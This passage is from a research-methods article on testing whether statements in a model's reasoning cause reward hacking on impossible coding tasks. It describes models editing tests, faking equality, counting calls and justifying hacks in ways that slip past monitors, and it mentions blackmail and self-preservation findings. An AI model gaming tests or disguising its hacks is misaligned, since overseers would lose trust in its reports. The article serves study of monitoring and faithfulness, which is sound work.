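Models passed by editing the tests, creating objects that compare as equal to anything, writing special code for the tested inputs, or counting calls so the function could return a different result the second time. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench ones. Researchers can identify these hacks without a judge.

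### The idea can return outside the trace

If a researcher deletes a statement from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again in a code comment, which puts the idea back in context for the rest of the run. In one of the tasks, GPT-5 created an object that equals any string and commented that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's assertion and explained in a comment why the original couldn't be right. Some of the reasoning may also be inside tool calls, because Zhong and colleagues gave the models a "thinking" tool in the more elaborate of their two setups.

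Feedback can also reintroduce a deleted idea. The models could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. If a researcher deletes the remark that two tests contradict each other, the next failure report may lead the model to notice the contradiction again.

The search for removed content that reappears should cover comments, tool calls and later turns as well as the trace. A program can strip comments from the code between turns without changing how the code runs. Allowing only one submission removes feedback from earlier submissions, and the model will probably still hack often enough to study. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the average hack rate across models was 33% with one submission and 38% with several.

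### Detectors miss statements and flag innocent ones

Exploit-acknowledging statements can be hard to identify accurately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* used 103 rollouts of Qwen3.5-27B on conflicting tasks, 42 of which ended in a hack. A judge labelled each sentence-length piece of text as hacking or not. It had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect.

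F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If the two are equally common, the judge misses about 22% of the hacking sentences, and about 22% of the sentences it flags aren't hacking sentences. A trace with five exploit-acknowledging statements would then lose all five only about 30% of the time (0.784⁵), assuming the misses are independent. Hacked rollouts in this dataset also contain nearly 2,500 pieces of text each, so the judge has many chances to miss a statement.

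Some flagged sentences only discussed a hack, which the model sometimes went on to reject. The researchers therefore used a second judge to keep only sentences in which the model commits to the hack. A third judge looked for sentences in which the model declines to hack. Its instructions include a borderline case, in which the model accepts that the test file has a bug but then tries to get round it with "some kind of state". The model sounds resigned, but it is still working toward a hack, so the sentence doesn't count as declining.

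The third judge also had instructions to label each sentence by its own content, whatever the model did next. Without this rule, a judge might label a sentence a commitment because it can see the hack that follows, and the test would then delete statements that just happened to precede hacks. The judge could still read up to 500 tokens after the sentence, and hiding that text would be safer for a deletion test.

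Simple phrase lists do worse. In a different setting of the thought-editing experiment described earlier, the researchers tried to replace a model's refusals and examined 30 failures. In 83% of them, the program missed the refusal because of its wording. For example, it looked for "I should refuse" but not "I should decline this request".

Justifications are probably the hardest statements to detect, because they can look like ordinary engineering. In one impossible task, the tests wrongly gave priority to an outdated name for a database setting. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote matching code and called it backward compatibility, and a monitor built on Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of hacks on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench ones.

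Some hacked rollouts may contain no statement acknowledging the exploit. The researchers used 24 hacked Qwen rollouts to build their interventions, and in five of them the judge labelled none of the reasoning as hacking. The model may have hacked without saying so, or the judge may have missed what it wrote. A person would have to read those five rollouts to find out.

The detector that chooses statements to test should be strict, so that every tested sentence really does acknowledge the exploit. Checking whether those statements return takes a broader detector, because a single missed paraphrase can undo the deletion. Human reviewers should check samples of both detectors' output, separately for each type of statement, since an overall F1 score could hide that a detector finds most plans but few justifications.

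### Edits can have effects of their own

A model may ignore or correct an edit that reads like something it didn't write, as in the blackmail experiment. The best remedy is to have the model write the replacement itself. EleutherAI's measure of naturalness can help reject the worst edits, but it can't confirm that the rest seem natural to the model.

Whether a replacement is natural also depends on the sampling settings. Macar and colleagues used settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones, under which a model may never write a sentence that it would sometimes write under looser settings. Researchers should therefore sample the original trace and all the continuations with the same settings.

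Negation has the opposite problem, because the model may obey the new sentence as an instruction. Instructions can greatly change how often a model hacks. GPT-5's hack rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest prompt Zhong and colleagues tried, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Qwen3.5-27B's hack rate fell from 27% to 2% when researchers added a list of integrity principles to its prompt. Most of that reduction disappeared when they added a sentence in which the task's owner told the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing.

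These results show that an instruction can stop most hacks, whatever caused them, though text in a trace may influence the model less than text in a prompt. So if replacing a sentence with "I shouldn't return those stored answers" stops a hack, that is little evidence that the hack depended on the original sentence.

To test whether the negated sentence works as an instruction, a researcher can insert it into traces that never contained the original. If hacking falls by as much in those traces as it does when the negation replaces the original, the negated sentence is working as an instruction.

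Negating a factual statement creates a different problem, because the model can check the negated claim against the tests. A better negation reverses the statement without misdescribing the task. For example, "Nothing requires me to pass every test" is true under the benchmark's instructions but still opposes the justification that passing is what counts.

### The cut may come too late

Deleting a statement will have little effect if the model had already committed to the hack. A 2026 experiment on a different behaviour shows how early a model can commit. Qwen3.5-35B estimated quantities for a user whose bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The experimenter cut 250 traces at several points and continued them both with the original prompt and with the causes swapped.

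Swapping the causes at the start of the reasoning changed the share of estimates on the originally favoured side by 62 percentage points. Swapping them a fifth of the way through changed it by only 26 points, because the reasoning written so far already favoured one side. One trace stopped midway through a calculation about crochet stitches and contained no estimate or stated intention. When the experimenter continued it with no bet in the prompt, 19 of 24 estimates were still on the side the bet had favoured.

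In 147 of the traces, the model stated which side it intended its answer to fall on. In 81% of these, the statement came after the answer had settled, so deleting it would probably have changed little. A researcher who deleted only those statements might conclude that the reasoning didn't matter, even though most of the bias was in the earlier arithmetic.

Measuring the hack rate at several points before the statement can reveal whether the model had already committed to the hack. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues set a reasonable standard in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), which covers the related question of whether a model is about to stop reasoning. They resampled 50 continuations from each point and kept only points where at least 45 agreed. Even 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%, so a few continuations wouldn't be enough to show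 that a model has committed.

A high hack rate measured from a point before the statement can also mislead. If the model nearly always goes on to write the statement, and hacks because of it, the rate will already be high. Telling this apart from a model that was already committed to hacking requires keeping the statement out and checking whether the hacks continue.

Position can also distort comparisons between types of statement. For example, if admissions tend to come later than discoveries, they would seem less important because less remained to be decided. Ivanova and colleagues faced a similar problem, since longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so they balanced their examples by prompt and by length, in steps of 500 tokens. A deletion test should similarly remove neutral sentences from positions that match those of the statements.

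### Keeping only silent rollouts selects honest ones

Suppose a researcher cuts a trace just before the statement, and the model writes a different sentence there. Comparing rollouts that follow the new sentence with rollouts that follow the original fairly tests the effect of writing one instead of the other. Both groups have the same text up to the cut, and the model computes its internal state from that text, so only random sampling determines which sentence comes next. No hidden difference between the groups could have caused both the original sentence and the hack.

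If do(*s*) means that the researcher puts the sentence *s* there, then

P(hack | *x*, *s*) = P(hack | *x*, do(*s*)),

where *x* is all the text before the cut. Observing that the model wrote *s* at this point is as good as making it write *s*. People can't usually be studied this way, because someone who chooses to say something may differ in many unseen ways from someone who doesn't.

The argument fails if the researcher selects rollouts by what happens later. Statements about the gap in the tests are more common in hacks than in honest solutions, so keeping only rollouts without such statements favours those that became honest for other reasons.

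The bias can be large. Suppose the statement has no effect, and the model hacks in 50 of 100 rollouts with or without it. After the statement is cut, the model mentions the gap in 40 of the 50 hacks but in only 10 of the 50 honest rollouts. A researcher who discards every rollout with a mention keeps 10 hacks and 40 honest solutions, for a hack rate of 20%. The rate with the statement in place is 50%, so the statement appears to raise hacking by 30 percentage points.

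In general, if the true hack rate is *h*, a share *a* of the hacks mention the gap and a share *b* of the honest rollouts do, the hack rate among the rollouts that remain is

*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*)].

This equals *h* only when *a* and *b* are equal. The 35-point dependence in the Roman numerals example could include a lot of this bias, since it also came from rollouts in which the idea happened not to appear.

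The stricter measure used by Macar and colleagues has the same problem. Selection should make a statement look more important than it is, so the small effects they found for self-preservation remarks are fairly reliable, but the larger effects for planning sentences are less so. A rollout that never contains anything like a plan to blackmail the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of what effect removing the first such sentence had.

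Filtering both groups is a partial remedy. In the example, applying the same filter to rollouts that follow the statement would also leave 10 hacks and 40 honest solutions, so the false effect would disappear. But a model that has just written the statement may be less likely to repeat it, in which case more of its hacks would pass the filter and the comparison would still exaggerate the effect.

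A better method replaces sentences without discarding rollouts. Whenever a new sentence restates the exploit, the model generates that sentence again from the same preceding text and continues. In the example, the 40 hacks that would have mentioned the gap stay in the sample with the mention replaced, and the hack rate remains 50%. The resilience procedure already resamples repeatedly in a similar way. The important change is to keep every rollout in the final count.

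Sometimes the model doesn't produce an acceptable sentence within the allowed number of attempts. Dropping those rollouts would reintroduce selection bias, so the researcher should calculate the hack rate twice, counting them all as hacks and then all as honest. If 10 rollouts out of 100 fail this way and 45 of the other 90 are hacks, the hack rate lies between 45% and 55%.

Even with this method, the model may replace the statement with another, such as "I'll solve it properly", which could have its own effect. The method therefore measures the difference between writing the statement and writing whatever the model would otherwise have written.

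Researchers can also report results with and without any filter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how models reason about cues in a user's message and cues in a tool's output. The researchers excluded transcripts in which the model seemed to know it was being tested; their judge flagged less than 3% on average. The exclusion did not reduce the difference between the two kinds of cue by more than 0.002 for any model, though the researchers acknowledge that judge errors and selection effects are still possible. A filter for exploit-acknowledging statements would remove a far larger share of transcripts, so reporting the unfiltered result would matter more.

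### How many rollouts are enough?

To detect a fall in the hack rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each version of the trace needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent rollouts. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 50% to 40%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 rollouts per version. The fall from 80% to 45% in the Roman numerals example needs only 27. The fall from 80% to 69.5% after a single deletion needs 265.

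Those numbers apply to one trace. A thousand rollouts from the same trace can show very precisely what a statement does there, but they aren't independent evidence about other traces. If a researcher wants the average effect over many traces, the standard error is approximately

√( *τ*² / *K* + [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*K* × *m*) ),

where *K* is the number of traces, *m* is the number of rollouts per version from each trace, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect between traces.

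Suppose *τ* is 20 points, the hack rates are 50% and 40%, and each version gets 1,000 rollouts. The 95% interval extends about 13 points either way if those rollouts come from 10 traces (100 each), but only about 6 points if they come from 100 traces (10 each).

Large experiments can still produce effects that don't replicate. In a 16,000-rollout experiment on eight models, one researcher attributed a 22-point effect in a Qwen3 model to its written remarks about being evaluated. The effect disappeared when the researcher tested a separate sample using an analysis fixed in advance.

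Showing that a hack persists without the statement requires a different kind of test from showing that it depends on the statement. Suppose a model hacks in 10 of 20 rollouts with the statement and 9 of 20 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 36 percentage points to a rise of 26, so removing the statement could still have a large effect.

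A researcher who wants to conclude that the hack persists should choose a margin beforehand, such as 10 percentage points, and treat any smaller change in the hack rate as negligible. The conclusion is justified if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This is an equivalence test, and it uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the statement makes no difference and the hack rate is 50%, about 430 rollouts per version give an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many.

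### A design for impossible coding tasks

The following design is a proposal that combines methods from the studies above. No published experiment seems to have carried it out.

The conflicting version of the benchmark is the better choice, because no function can legitimately return two different answers to the same call. A one-off alteration could occasionally leave the task solvable. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original solution or an empty one passed. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

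Qwen3.5-27B is a convenient first model because its parameters are downloadable and the 103 labelled rollouts are public. A second model should have learned to hack through reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with exploitable rewards, and both models also hacked in new environments unlike those in training. The trained GPT-OSS model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, so it would provide many admissions to remove.

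For each trace, the researcher would prepare six versions:

| Version | Text the model continues from | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | All the reasoning before the hack | Baseline for deletion |
| Deletion | The same reasoning without the statement | Intact trace |
| Unrelated removal | The same reasoning without a neutral sentence of similar length and position | Deletion |
| Resampling after the statement | The trace up to and including the statement | Baseline for resampling |
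| Resampling | The trace up to just before the statement, with later restatements replaced one sentence at a time | Resampling after the statement |
| Negation | The trace up to just before the statement, followed by a sentence with the opposite meaning | Resampling |

Deletion and resampling need separate baselines because deletion keeps the later reasoning, while resampling replaces it. The main comparison should be between resampling without the statement and resampling after it, as in the experiments on remarks about being tested. Rewriting sentences could also disrupt the trace, so the model should rewrite neutral sentences equally often in some of the rollouts that follow the statement.

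Results should be reported separately for each of the four types of statement. In a task whose tests conflict, a discovery might be "these two tests contradict each other", and a plan might be "I could count the calls and return 3 the second time". A justification might be "the task only counts if everything passes", and an admission might be "this is a hack". The experiment should exclude sentences that contain working code, because removing them would remove part of the hack.

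Researchers should classify each rollout as a successful hack, an honest submission or neither. Without any intervention, Qwen3.5-27B hacked in 27% of test rollouts, submitted honest code in 60% and did neither in 13%. A rise in that last share under the intervention would suggest disruption. A judge should also check the code for attempted hacks, since a hack that fails the tests would otherwise count as no hack.

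Recording which trick the model used would be useful. If removing a plan to count calls left the hack rate unchanged but the model switched to writing special code for the tested inputs, the plan would have determined how the model cheated but not whether it did.

The hack rate from the intact trace should be neither very high nor very low, so that an edit can raise or lower it. Researchers can adjust the rate by wording the prompt more or less strictly. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, o3 hacked more than 85% of the time under loose instructions and 33% under strict ones. Researchers can also choose traces with intermediate rates, but they must then measure the effect with new rollouts, because traces picked for a high rate in one batch will tend to have a lower rate in the next, even without an edit.

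With 60 traces for each type of statement and 20 rollouts per version, the main comparison would have about an 84% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points, assuming the average effect is zero and traces vary as much as before. The public dataset has only 42 hacked traces, and not all of them contain every type of statement, so the researcher would have to generate more.

Testing one type of statement could take a lot of compute. Six versions of 60 traces, with 20 rollouts each, come to 7,200 rollouts. A full Qwen rollout took about three hours on an H200 data-centre chip, so the total could reach 21,600 chip-hours. Continuations that begin partway through a trace would take less time, and stopping after the first submission would save more. Starting with Zhong and colleagues' simpler LiveCodeBench setup, which has no tools and at most ten turns, would probably take the least compute.

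The researcher should fix the readings before running anything:

- If the hack rate is lower when the model can't write the statement, the 95% interval excludes zero, and rewriting neutral sentences doesn't lower it as much, the hacks depend partly on the statement.
- If the 90% interval lies within 10 points of zero, the model has no substantial need to write the statement. A backup cause could still have taken over.
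- If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive.
- If negation lowers the hack rate but removal doesn't, the new sentence is probably acting as an instruction.
- If resampling lowers the rate but deletion doesn't, the later reasoning probably already contained the idea.

A statement with a small but real effect could meet both of the first two conditions. The researcher should then report a dependence that is too small to matter. Testing four types of statement raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19%, if the tests are independent. A threshold of 1.25% for each type would correct for this.

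Results from impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that a model could solve honestly. Removing a plan to cheat might have a larger effect on solvable tasks, because the model still has another way to pass. Researchers have released a training environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack ordinary programming problems without being prompted to. This environment would be well suited to repeating the experiment.

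### What closed models don't allow

Outside researchers can't run most of this design on models whose developers show only summaries of the reasoning. Editing the summary would change nothing, because the model doesn't continue from it.

Outsiders can still resample whole actions, as Kroiz and colleagues did with o3 and GPT-5, but this replaces the hidden reasoning along with the action. They can also edit the model's visible output. For example, a researcher could remove GPT-5's comment about "flexible equality" from the code before its next turn and compare the result with removing a neutral comment. This would show whether the comment affects later hacks in the same run, but not whether the hidden reasoning led to the first one.

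The developers have the full reasoning and could run the complete design themselves. They could also let outside investigators do it, but the investigators would need to run the model from edited traces. Access to transcripts alone wouldn't be enough, and that was all METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.
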